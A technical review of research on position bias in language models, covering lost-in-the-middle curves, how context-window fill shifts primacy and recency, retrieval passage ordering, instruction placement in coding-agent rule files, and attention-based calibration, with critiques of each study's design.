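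Cheng and colleagues count a reordering as a valid test only if it leaves the expected answer unchanged. Shuffling the sections of a scientific paper fails this condition, so comparing with human choices is often the only practical test for a single long document.

A model may agree with people partly because both favor certain positions. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, studied 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least twelve readers. Readers highlighted early and long sentences more often, so a program that kept the first fifth of each document appeared to agree with them. That agreement disappeared when the researchers compared each highlighted sentence with unhighlighted ones of similar depth and length in the same document. GPT-5.4, which ranked sentences by importance, still kept the highlighted sentences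 19.6 percentage points more often than the matched ones, about the same as a single human reader (18.2 points), so its agreement with readers goes well beyond a shared preference for openings. Because the comparison removes the effect of position, the results don't establish whether GPT-5.4 uses the opening too much.

A model can ignore the order of its input and still choose from different positions than people do. A program that always selects the longest sentences, for example, will differ from people in this way if long sentences tend to come late. Olabisi and Agrawal found the reverse, a dependence on order that a comparison with people would have missed. It appeared when the tweets came in blocks, but when the tweets were mixed, human summaries showed no more preference for any position than the models' did.

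## Filling the context window step by step

Early tests gave conflicting results on whether models neglect the middle of an input. Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped curve on inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while ∞Bench, a 2024 set of tests with inputs of about 100,000 tokens, showed no such curve. Veseli and colleagues proposed that the results differ because the inputs filled different shares of the models' context windows. To test this, they asked the same questions at seven input lengths, from 6 per cent of the window to all of it.

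### Six models and seven lengths

The six open models have windows of about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, with two models at each size. The table shows roughly how many tokens each pair received at five of the seven lengths, omitting 12 and 75 per cent.

| Models | 6% | 25% | 38% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, Gemma-2-27B | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B | 1,900 | 8,000 | 12,200 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
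| Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B | 7,700 | 32,000 | 48,600 | 64,000 | 128,000 |

Each of the four datasets has 100 items, and each item has two true-or-false questions. In one item, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which one sentence of the text answers. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining two sentences. The other datasets involve people in rooms with certain features, a rule about anyone who has two given traits, and objects that someone moves between two boxes. The people and objects are fictional, so a model can't answer from memory.

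Veseli and colleagues turned these sentences into a short narrative, placed it at the beginning, middle or end of the input, and filled the rest with irrelevant text. Earlier tests rarely filled a large window, partly because of the cost. Running all the experiments on GPT-4 Turbo, which has a 128,000-token window, cost about $10,000.

Guessing would get 50 per cent of these questions right, and some models did not score far above that even without any irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-70B answered 60 per cent of the reasoning questions about boxes correctly, which leaves little room for position to make a difference.

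### Three indices

If F, M and L are a model's accuracy when the relevant text is first, in the middle and last, the primacy index is F − M and the recency index is L − M. A third index, for the lost-in-the-middle effect, is the sum of these two differences if both are positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model scores 85 per cent with the text first, 70 in the middle and 90 at the end. Primacy is 15 points and recency is 20, so the third index is 35 and the curve is U-shaped. Now suppose the scores are 60, 70 and 90. Recency is still 20, but primacy is −10, so the third index is 0. This curve rises steadily, which is distance-based bias.

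A small change in one score can change the third index sharply. With scores of 71, 70 and 90 the index is 21, but it drops to 0 if the first score falls by one point. It also can't go below zero, so chance alone raises its average. For a model with no position bias whose three scores varied independently, the index would average about 0.85 times the standard error of one score. That is 3.7 points for 100 questions at 75 per cent accuracy, although the real figure is smaller because the same questions are used at every position. The primacy and recency indices have neither problem and are easier to interpret.

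### From a U to a rising line

Averaged over models and datasets, the third index peaked when the input filled about 25 per cent of the window for reasoning and 38 per cent for retrieval. The experiment tested no lengths between these two, so the difference between the tasks may not mean much. The index fell sharply once the input filled more than half the window.

This happened because the recency index grew until the input filled half the window and then levelled off, while the primacy index held fairly steady up to that point and then fell sharply. For retrieval, primacy was already below zero at half the window. With a full window, Llama-3-70B's reasoning was most accurate when the relevant text came last, less accurate when it was in the middle and least accurate when it came first. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B also clearly showed this distance-based bias.

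Accuracy at the end held up, so the U-shaped curve's disappearance can't be explained by accuracy falling to the level of guessing everywhere. In reasoning, accuracy with the text in the middle or at the end was even higher when the window was full than when it was between half and three quarters full.

The same trends appeared with a second set of evenly spaced input lengths and with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model with the same context window as Llama-3.1-70B. Veseli and colleagues also built a more realistic test from 100 questions about obscure facts, which a set of models had answered correctly with the right Wikipedia page but not without it. They placed that page among irrelevant ones. The dip in the middle was again clearest in shorter inputs, and in longer inputs accuracy fell as the page moved towards the start.

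### Reasoning after successful retrieval

The retrieval question asks for a fact that the reasoning question needs, so Veseli and colleagues could compare reasoning accuracy when the model answered the retrieval question correctly with its accuracy when it did not. The table gives both accuracies as percentages averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Retrieval wrong | Retrieval right |
|---|---|---|
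| Llama-3.1-70B | 42 | 76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 | 74 |
| Llama-3-70B | 52 | 76 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 39 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38 | 82 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 50 | 79 |

Position also mattered much less when retrieval had succeeded. For some models, including Mistral-Small, reasoning accuracy was then almost the same at every position, but it dropped markedly in the middle when retrieval had failed. Veseli and colleagues conclude that most of the position bias in reasoning comes from retrieval.

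This is plausible, but the design probably exaggerates the link. The two questions in a pair always have the same answer, true or false. A model that can't find the relevant text and always answers "false" would therefore get both questions right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the other half. Its measured reasoning accuracy would be 100 per cent when it got the retrieval question right and zero when it didn't, although it had neither retrieved nor reasoned.

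The real scores show signs of this. Guessing after failed retrieval would give a score of 50 per cent, but four of the six models scored well below that, and Llama-3.3-70B scored only 15 per cent on the dataset with rules. The test would be cleaner if the answers to the retrieval and reasoning questions were unrelated.

### Share of the window or number of tokens

The experiment rules out the explanation that the curve changes shape at a fixed number of tokens. An input of about 8,000 tokens fills the whole window of Llama-3-70B, which then does best with the relevant text at the end. The same number of tokens fills a quarter of Qwen2.5-32B's window and 6 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, and Veseli and colleagues still find a U-shaped curve for both models. The distance from the start of the input to the question is about the same in all three cases, so it can't fully explain the difference either.

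The share of the window an input fills may matter only as an indicator of how long the input is compared with the model's training texts, because developers who give a model a longer window usually train it on longer texts too. Veseli and colleagues suggest something similar, though only as a hypothesis, that models may see more short texts in training or that position bias may be more common in short texts.

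A 2023 result is evidence against the idea that primacy fades as the context window fills. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo on twenty passages, which filled most of one version's window and only a small part of the other's. The two versions scored almost the same, and both did far better with the gold document first than in the middle. If OpenAI trained both versions on similar texts, training would explain this result better than the share of the window filled.

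Newer results also show that primacy can vary a good deal at a fixed input length. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) moved a gold document through ten positions among nine distractors, using 800 of the 2023 questions. They compared Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, with two state-space models of similar size. A state-space model has no attention and carries information forward in a fixed-size state that it updates with each token. All three models were trained on the same texts.

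| Model | Primacy (points) | Recency (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (transformer) | +5.2 | +7.5 |
| Mamba-2.8B (state-space) | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| Mamba2-2.7B (state-space) | −1.8 | +10.5 |

All three models did better with the gold document at the end than in the middle, but only the transformer also did better with it at the start. The models differ in depth and positional encoding as well as attention, so the cause is uncertain. A comparison of two more similar models, a pure state-space model and one with some attention layers added, showed a 1.9-point difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

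Changing the wording and layout of the prompt had effects at least as large. In one state-space model, putting the question both before and after the documents raised primacy from 0 to 10.3 points. A different template cut the transformer's primacy from 7.0 points to 0.5. These tests used only 200 questions, and the templates differed in several ways at once, but the results show that primacy can change even when the model and its window stay the same.

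*LongCrafter* (2026) gives evidence that training affects position bias. It compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B further trained on different datasets, with the gold document placed 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. Versions of each model started from the same weights. Those trained on the LongCrafter data found the document almost every time, wherever it was. Other versions got worse as it moved later, falling to about 71 per cent for one Llama version and 40 per cent for one Qwen version. This decline is the opposite of distance-based bias.

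The most direct test would train otherwise identical models on texts of different lengths. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) come closest in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, but they vary only the test length. They trained models with about a million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on sequences up to eight times as long. Each sequence contained four key-value pairs, and the model had to return the value for one key. The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was when the requested pair was in the last quarter of the sequence than when it was in the first. The gated version has an extra component that can suppress the output of attention.

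| Model | 96 tokens | 192 | 384 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | −10.9 | +6.4 | +1.0 | +15.2 |
| Gated attention | −15.9 | −6.6 | +10.3 | +0.2 |

Both models favoured the opening at the length they had trained on. At eight times that length, the standard model favoured the end and the gated one showed no position bias. An explanation based on training length predicts a change in this direction, but the evidence is weak. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and at 96 tokens the spread between runs was 16.5 points for the standard model and 13.4 for the gated one. The models had also barely learned the task. Overall accuracy was 26 to 35 per cent, and guessing at random among the four values would give 25 per cent.

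### The same shift in video models

Models that process video show a similar change in the curve, with an extra stage at the start. Xia, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Video-LevelGauge*, tested 27 of them on 1,177 multiple-choice questions about short clips. They inserted each clip at ten positions among nine other videos of the same type, averaging about seven minutes in total. They divided accuracy at each position by accuracy on the clip alone, so a score of 100 per cent means the surrounding video did not lower accuracy.

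They then varied the length for eight models. Three, Video-XL2, LongVILA and LLaVA-OV, favoured the opening in short inputs, had a U-shaped curve in longer ones and favoured the end in the longest. This fits Wan and colleagues' suggestion that lead bias is an early stage of the U, and Veseli and colleagues' finding that the U later gives way to distance-based bias. Qwen2.5-VL and LongVA, however, had U-shaped curves at every length.

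Xia and colleagues measured the length of the input but not its share of the window, so their results can't show whether length or share causes the shift. The bias also varied with the surrounding material. It was mild when the surrounding video was a blank template, stronger among several real videos, and strongest when the input included long stretches of text. Larger models had flatter curves. For LLaVA-Video, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.3 points with 7 billion parameters and 3.7 points with 72 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the flattest curve, and its accuracy averaged 98 per cent of what it achieved when given the clip alone.

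### Choosing from a long list

All these tests have a correct answer in a known place. A model that has to choose from a long list may behave differently, because it can give a reasonable answer without reading to the end. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) asked five open models to search for the strongest steel in a dataset of 312 compositions. At each step, the model saw the strengths of the steels it had already tested and a randomly ordered, numbered list of the rest, and replied with the number of the steel to test next. Thinking mode was off.

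Since the order was random, a model without position bias would choose from every part of the list equally often. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose mostly from near the start and almost never from beyond the first 100 places. Gemma 4 31B chose from more of the list but strongly favoured certain places. Demir and colleagues measure the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's choices and even ones:

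D = Σ q log(q / u)

Here q is the share of choices that fall at a given position, and u is the share expected without bias. D is zero when the choices are spread evenly. A model that chose evenly from only the first quarter of the list would have a D of log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms.

To reduce the bias, they also ran a tournament in which the model picked a winner from each batch of 20 steels, then chose among the winners. The table shows D for the full list and, for each method, the average number of steps to find the strongest steel. Choosing at random takes about 159 steps.

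| Model | D, full list | Steps, full list | Steps, batches of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.47 | 87.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.36 | 53.3 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 44.2 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.85 | 48.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.75 | 50.4 | 52.7 |

(For Qwen3.5-397B, the "full list" figures come from batches of up to 300 steels, to save cost.)

Choices in the small batches were much less biased, but only DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the strongest steel sooner. Qwen3.5-397B, which was nearly as biased on the full list, took longer. A smaller batch removes some of the position bias but also prevents the model from comparing all the steels at once. On another task, with 921 magnetic alloys, batches helped every model.

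The steels were numbered in order, so a preference for small numbers would look the same as a preference for early text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices became rare around number 100, where the numbers go from two digits to three, though this may be a coincidence. Numbering the steels at random would separate the two explanations.

A nearly full window can't be the cause. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on this model family, describes the models as designed for contexts of a million tokens. Even at 100 tokens per steel, the list would fill only about 3 per cent of that window.

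### Hundreds of thousands of tokens

On simple lookups, some recent models show no position bias even when their windows are nearly full. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, inserted 20 invented snippets of dialogue into the transcript of the television series *Friends*, evenly spaced from start to end. In one, Monica's favourite ice cream flavour is honey lavender. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking mode off, was asked 26 questions about the snippets in a single prompt and answered them in a single reply. It got all 26 right at each of seven input lengths, from 13 to 92 per cent of its window of about a million tokens.

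Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They filled the input with up to 7,000 facts about how strongly particular drugs act on particular proteins, many of them nearly identical, and asked for exact values. The model answered every question correctly, even when the facts took up 97.5 per cent of its 200,000-token window. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to zero at 3,000 facts in all five runs. Position alone can't explain that failure, because it affected facts everywhere in the input.

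These results are evidence against a general rule that models lose information from the opening once the window is more than half full. But the tasks are easy, and accuracy of 100 per cent can't reveal a bias that might appear in harder ones. Zahn and Chana suggest that facts with unique identifiers are easier to find than passages on a topic. McKinnon's questions are also easy because nothing in the transcript except the snippets answers them.

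Models do make errors on harder lookups. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on locating passages in long transcripts. When the wording matched exactly, accuracy stayed above 95 per cent up to 400,000 tokens and fell to 84 per cent at 900,000. When the wording matched only approximately, accuracy fell from about 85 to 69 per cent. The paper reports results by length, not position, so they don't show whether the errors were concentrated in one part of the transcript.

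To save computation, DeepSeek-V3.2's attention uses a selected set of earlier tokens instead of all of them. In *HISA* (2026), which tested inputs only up to 128,000 tokens, the model found a planted fact almost perfectly at every depth and length. When the researchers replaced its selection method with a cruder one that picks whole blocks of 128 tokens, without retraining the model, accuracy fell noticeably, especially in the middle. *MISA* (2026) reports the same failures at intermediate depths once the input exceeds about 32,000 tokens. A dip in the middle of a long input can therefore come from a shortcut in how the model computes attention.

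Finding an item by its place is also different from finding a fact by its content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, gave models short lists and asked for, say, the second-to-last item. Claude Opus 4.6 got this wrong 27 per cent of the time with a list of four letters. With lists of 20 items, Qwen3.5-9B named the right item 84 per cent of the time when counting from the start and 16 per cent when counting from the end. The models could usually say how long the lists were, so the problem wasn't counting. This weakness is separate from position bias, but it means a model with a perfect score on planted facts may still fail to find the last few entries in a log.

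Among current models, the shape of the curve still depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was highest at the two ends of the text and lowest in the middle when models filled in a missing word or paragraph. When they filled in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle, apparently because they relied on words that the sentence shared with its surroundings.

Few results separate the effect of position from that of length for the newest models on the longest inputs. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. For most, scores fell steadily up to 128,000 tokens, and beyond that the models diverged sharply, but the curves plot scores only against length. Rizwan and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with a million-token window, published benchmark scores but no accuracy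 by position. They propose a test that would count the bias as fixed if accuracy at the two ends differed by at most 5 points. Measuring accuracy at eleven depths to within 7 points would take 2,156 inputs, or about 2.2 billion tokens at the full length of the window.

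## When the surrounding text resembles what the model needs

The effect of position also depends on what fills the rest of the input. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Xiaomi's model MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 per cent of school maths problems when the problem came at the end of 64,000 tokens of other maths problems with their solutions, but only 8 per cent when it was in the middle. When the surrounding text was the same amount of Wikipedia and news text, the model solved 98 per cent at the end and 100 per cent in the middle.

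### Maths problems among other maths problems

These figures come from Context Rot Evaluation, a test that varies position, length and surrounding text separately. Each input is about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long, with one target problem in the middle or at the end. The target comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The rest of the input is other GSM8K problems with worked solutions, other GSM8K problems without solutions, or neutral prose. The researchers used 50 target problems per condition and tested five models, then newer models from four of the same companies.

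The table shows accuracy in per cent at 64,000 tokens (60,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2), first with the target at the end and then with it in the middle. The neutral-prose results cover only the first five models.

| Model | Among solved problems | Among unsolved problems | In neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 | 90 → 58 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 | 98 → 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 → 56 | 82 → 34 | 86 → 72 |
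| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 | 98 → 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 60 | 98 → 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 84 → 30 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 64 | – |

Among solved problems, two of the four newer models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, did no worse in the middle, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4 points and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32. Among unsolved problems, all four lost between 18 and 54 points at this length, and between 16 and 56 across the three lengths. Thinking mode did not clearly prevent these losses, since GLM-5.1 ran without it and the other three with it.

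When the surrounding text was neutral prose, three of the first five models changed by at most two points. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Qwen2.5-7B lost 32 points, and 28 on a second sample of problems, so this small model has a position bias that does not depend on similar text.

With 50 problems, each is worth two points, and a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points. The largest drops are far outside that margin, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 4-point drop among solved problems is a difference of two problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76 per cent in the middle of unsolved problems on one sample and 90 per cent on another.

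The loss also did not always grow with input length. For MiMo-v2-Flash, the loss among solved problems rose from 12 points at 8,000 tokens to 24 and then 88, but among unsolved problems it was 76, then 20, then 94. GLM-5.1 was the only one of the four newer models whose loss among unsolved problems grew steadily with length. The test never places the target at the start, so its results could fit either a U-shaped curve or a steady rise towards the end.

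Developers' published scores would not reveal such losses. In May 2026 the researchers checked the main result tables for the four newer models and found no results from any of seven well-known families of long-context tests, although all four developers reported scores on coding tests.

### Answering the wrong problem

The wrong answers suggest that models fail in the middle mostly because they answer a neighbouring problem instead, rather than because they make poor use of the text there. For the first five models, 76 per cent of the errors in the middle matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22 per cent of the errors at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are often small whole numbers, and the researchers think coincidence explains most of the 22 per cent. That figure is only a rough baseline for coincidence, because the models made few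 errors at the end.

Models differed in how often their wrong answers matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. When Qwen2.5-7B received 8,000 tokens of solved problems, all its errors in the middle matched the answer to the last problem in the input, so it probably repeated the nearest solution. When the neighbours had no solutions, 57 per cent of its errors matched some neighbour's answer, but only 5 per cent matched the last one's. At 64,000 tokens of solved problems, 98 per cent of the middle errors of Qwen and MiMo-v2-Flash matched a neighbour's answer, compared with 55 per cent for GLM-4.7-FlashX. DeepSeek-V3.2 made few errors at 8,000 tokens, and they rarely matched a neighbour's answer.

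The researchers also added a second copy of the target at the end of the input. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models within 4 points of their scores with the target only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, among solved problems, the second copy raised MiMo-v2-Flash from 8 to 96 per cent, a full recovery. Qwen reached only 84 per cent, compared with 94 when the target was only at the end, and GLM-4.7-FlashX reached 78, compared with 90. A copy at the end would help under either explanation, since it puts the target in the best place and also makes it the last question in the input.

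Putting both copies in the middle is more informative. Among 8,000 tokens of unsolved problems, this raised Kimi K2.5's score from 40 to 92 per cent, MiMo-v2-Flash's from 22 to 70 and GLM-5.1's from 64 to 86. Since the target was still in the middle, its position cannot fully explain these models' errors. Repetition may have helped by showing which problem to solve, though it also gives attention a second copy to draw on. It barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which rose from 68 to 72, and did not help Qwen among solved problems, where its score stayed at 4.

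Much depends on how the prompt marks the target, but the researchers do not publish the prompt. Among solved problems, the target stands out even without a label because it is the only one without a solution. Among unsolved problems, only a label could identify it, and at 64,000 tokens there are probably many hundreds of others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still solved 82 per cent, so the prompt almost certainly contains some kind of label. If that label is weak, the two positions pose different tasks, because a model would naturally answer the last problem but could identify a target in the middle only by its label.

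The researchers acknowledge that what they call positional sensitivity may partly be interference from other questions, and that their evidence does not fully separate the two. This caveat is serious for the newer models, because their losses are largest when the question is surrounded by other unsolved problems, where it is hardest to tell which one to answer. But interference from other questions can't explain Qwen's loss in neutral prose, which contains no competing problem.

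Similar text can lower accuracy even when the target is in the best position. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the researchers put the target at the end of 8,000 tokens of unsolved questions. MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 100 per cent with no other text to 54, and Qwen's from 90 to 46. The researchers attribute this to confusion between the question formats. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found a related weakness in synthetic maths problems, where irrelevant material disrupted both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic.

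A cleaner test would number all the problems and use the last line to ask for the answer to one of them. The request would then always come at the end, and only that problem's position would change.

### Passages from a search engine

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search picks passages that resemble the question, so it also returns distractors that look relevant.

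Hutter and colleagues found that random distractors removed most of the position effect in the larger models. They also tested ordinary search results, some of which contained the answer too. With these results, Llama-2 7B favoured the opening on Google queries. On HotpotQA, a second question set, its accuracy across five passages formed an inverted U, higher at the 2nd, 3rd and 4th places than at either end.

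Moving the gold document mattered less among 10 passages than among 5, so the effect did not grow with length at this scale. On HotpotQA, the effect was also slightly smaller with ordinary search results than with passages that lacked the answer, plausibly because search results can include a second passage with the answer, which makes the position of the first less important.

Cuconasu and colleagues asked whether a misleading passage also has more influence in some places than in others. To score how misleading a passage is, they give a model the question and that passage alone and allow it to decline to answer:

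DE = 1 − p(no response | question, passage)

The distracting effect (DE) of a passage that doesn't contain the answer is the probability that the model answers anyway. The passage is a hard distractor if its DE is above 0.8 and a weak one if below 0.2.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy followed a shallow U when the gold document was placed among four weak distractors, at 80.8, 79.0, 79.2, 79.9 and 82.7 per cent from the first position to the fifth. When the researchers moved a hard distractor through a set of weak ones, its distracting effect was also U-shaped, at 36 to 44 per cent near the ends and 28 to 34 per cent in the middle. So the positions that help the model use the gold document also increase the influence of a hard distractor.

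The published version of *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) includes an example in which Qwen2.5-7B is asked when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The accepted answer is 2002, the year of the Winter Games in Salt Lake City, and the relevant passage comes second. The model answered 1996 when a passage about the Summer Games came fifth, but 2002 when the same passage came third.

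Real search results contain both relevant and misleading passages. With the stronger search methods, more than 60 per cent of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten results, compared with 51 per cent for plain word matching. Better search therefore finds more misleading passages as well as more relevant ones.

To test whether order matters in practice, Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five search results in five ways. One arrangement put the highest-ranked passages where the model uses a gold document best. Another put them where hard distractors do the least harm. The table gives percentage accuracy over 1,500 questions.

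| Model | Best-ranked first | Best-ranked last | Random order | Best places for gold | Least harm from distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

Only one arrangement differed significantly from random order, for Qwen with ten passages and one search method, which is no more than chance would produce across dozens of comparisons. Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that position bias has a marginal effect in realistic systems. They explain that moving the top results to favoured positions moves both relevant and misleading passages there, so the effects cancel out.

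Their own figures suggest that cancellation is only part of the reason. In the five-passage test, moving a hard distractor from third place to fifth lowered Qwen's score by 1.2 points on average, while moving the gold document from its worst place to its best raised it by 3.7. A simpler reason is that there was little to gain. Qwen scored only 2.4 points higher with the gold document in the best place than in the average place, and that advantage matters mainly for questions where the search returns exactly one relevant passage. If one answer in ten changes between right and wrong when the passages are rearranged, the standard error of the difference over 1,500 questions is 0.8 points, so a gain of about one point would be hard to detect.

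The possible gain was smaller still because the models could answer many questions from memory. Llama 3.3 70B answered about 72 per cent correctly without any passages, so the search results added only two or three points in total. Qwen answered about 44 per cent without them, which left more room for passage order to matter.

The table shows a small pattern. Putting the best-ranked passage first, furthest from the question, gave the lowest or joint lowest score for all four models. With ten passages, it did so for three of the four. Putting the best-ranked passage last scored 1.3 points higher on average over both lengths. The models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent, but the change is easy to make.

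The inputs were also short, with five or ten passages of at most 256 tokens each, or less than 3,000 tokens in total. The finding applies to systems that add a handful of passages to a prompt, but it may not hold for systems that load hundreds of documents.

### One rule in an instruction file

Coding agents, which write and edit software on their own, usually load a file of project rules at the start of each session. The lines in this file resemble one another, as in the maths test, but they don't compete in the same way because the agent is supposed to follow all of them.

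McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether a rule's place in the file affects how often an agent follows it. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and the rule was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan put this rule at five places in a 250-line file, ran 50 sessions with the rule at each place, spread over five coding tasks, and measured the share of functions that had the comment.

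| Line of the rule | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that comply (%) | 67.7 | 63.2 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 61.8 |

Without an instruction file, none of 524 functions had the comment, so the compliance comes from the rule. McMillan found no significant difference between the positions (p = 0.83) and no sign of a U-shaped component (p = 0.94). A second file with a rule against such comments made no detectable difference either. The coding task mattered much more, with compliance at 45 per cent when the agent reworked an existing sidebar and 71 per cent when it built a new dashboard.

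The null result for position is weaker than the ones for file length and contradictory rules. For those two, a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by factors of about 10 and 19. For position, McMillan reports only that no difference was found, and estimates that the design rules out effects above about 6 points. That bound is probably optimistic, because it matches a calculation that treats every function as independent, although functions from the same session tend to succeed or fail together. In McMillan's simulations, the experiment would have detected a 10-point shift 99 per cent of the time.

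A bound of 6 to 10 points rules out a curve like that of GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, which had a 22-point gap, but not the gaps of two to four points that most current models show over twenty documents. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many sessions, or 1,000 for the five positions.

The experiment also tests positions in only a small part of the input. A 250-line file holds 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the requests that coding agents send to their models, one Claude Code request has 74,078 characters, of which tool definitions take up 57,346. Everything the agent then reads and writes comes after the file. Even at line 250, the rule is therefore still early in a long input, far from where the agent writes its last functions.

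Claude Code also presents the file in a way that may make the model more likely to follow each line. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code places the file directly after the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and adds a note that the file's instructions override the model's default behaviour and must be followed exactly.

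A decline within each session may be closer to a true effect of position. With each further function the agent wrote, the odds that the function had the comment fell by 5.6 per cent on average. At that rate, compliance of 80 per cent would fall to about 63 per cent after 15 more functions. Distance-based bias would produce a decline like this, because the rule moves further from the end of the input as the session goes on. But McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, and it varied by task. It was steep for the dashboard and absent, on average, for a login system. The kind of function also changes during a session, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of distance.

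Results for one simple rule may also not apply to others. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the instructions in 621 such files with 6,541 changes that agents made to real projects. Agents followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. Position can do little to change compliance with rules at either extreme, whereas compliance with McMillan's marker was about two-thirds and could have risen or fallen.

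## Measuring and correcting attention to each position

All these curves could arise if models give more attention weight to the ends of an input than to the middle, regardless of the text there. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Vicuna-7B, an open model with a 16,000-token window, using Liu and colleagues' questions and passages. They first measured the weights, then tried to remove the part that depends only on position.

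### Attention by document position

Hsieh and colleagues took the questions that Vicuna got wrong when the gold document was 10th of 20 and found the document each wrong answer most resembled. They measured resemblance with TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The wrong answers depended heavily on the first document. That document was originally also the top search result, but the pattern persisted after they shuffled the documents.

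They then averaged the attention weights that each document's tokens received just before the model began its answer, over all layers and heads. The averages formed a U when plotted by position, even after the documents were shuffled. Content also mattered, since the 10th document received more weight when it was the gold document than when it was a random one.

The document that the answer most resembled was among the half with the most attention in 526 of 712 cases (74 per cent), compared with about 50 per cent by chance. This is only a correlation, and because the sample consists entirely of failures with the gold document in the middle, it can't show how attention and answers are related when the model succeeds.

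### Removing the positional part

Hsieh and colleagues assume that the attention a document receives is the sum of a part due to its relevance, a part due to its position and some noise:

Attn(d, k) = rel(d) + bias(k) + ε

Here d is the document and k its position. If position simply adds to attention, a position that gets more attention than another with one document should also get more with any other document. This held for 83 per cent of the pairs checked. A document that gets more attention than another in one position should also get more in every other position, which held for 72 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both cases, so the assumption is a fair approximation. A version in which position multiplies attention instead of adding to it fitted almost equally well.

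The correction has three steps:

1. Put a dummy document, always the same text, in each position in turn and record its attention. Its relevance is constant, so any variation comes from position.
2. Subtract the dummy's attention at each position from the attention that the real document there receives. The remainder estimates the document's relevance.
3. Turn these estimates into shares with a softmax, and multiply the weights of each document's tokens so that the document ends up with its share. The total weight on all the documents stays the same.

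Suppose three documents of equal length receive 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35 of the attention. The softmax divides each estimate by a constant called the temperature, here 0.05, before exponentiating.

| Document | Measured attention | Dummy in the same place | Estimated relevance | New share | Weights multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 2nd | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 3.45 |
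| 3rd | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

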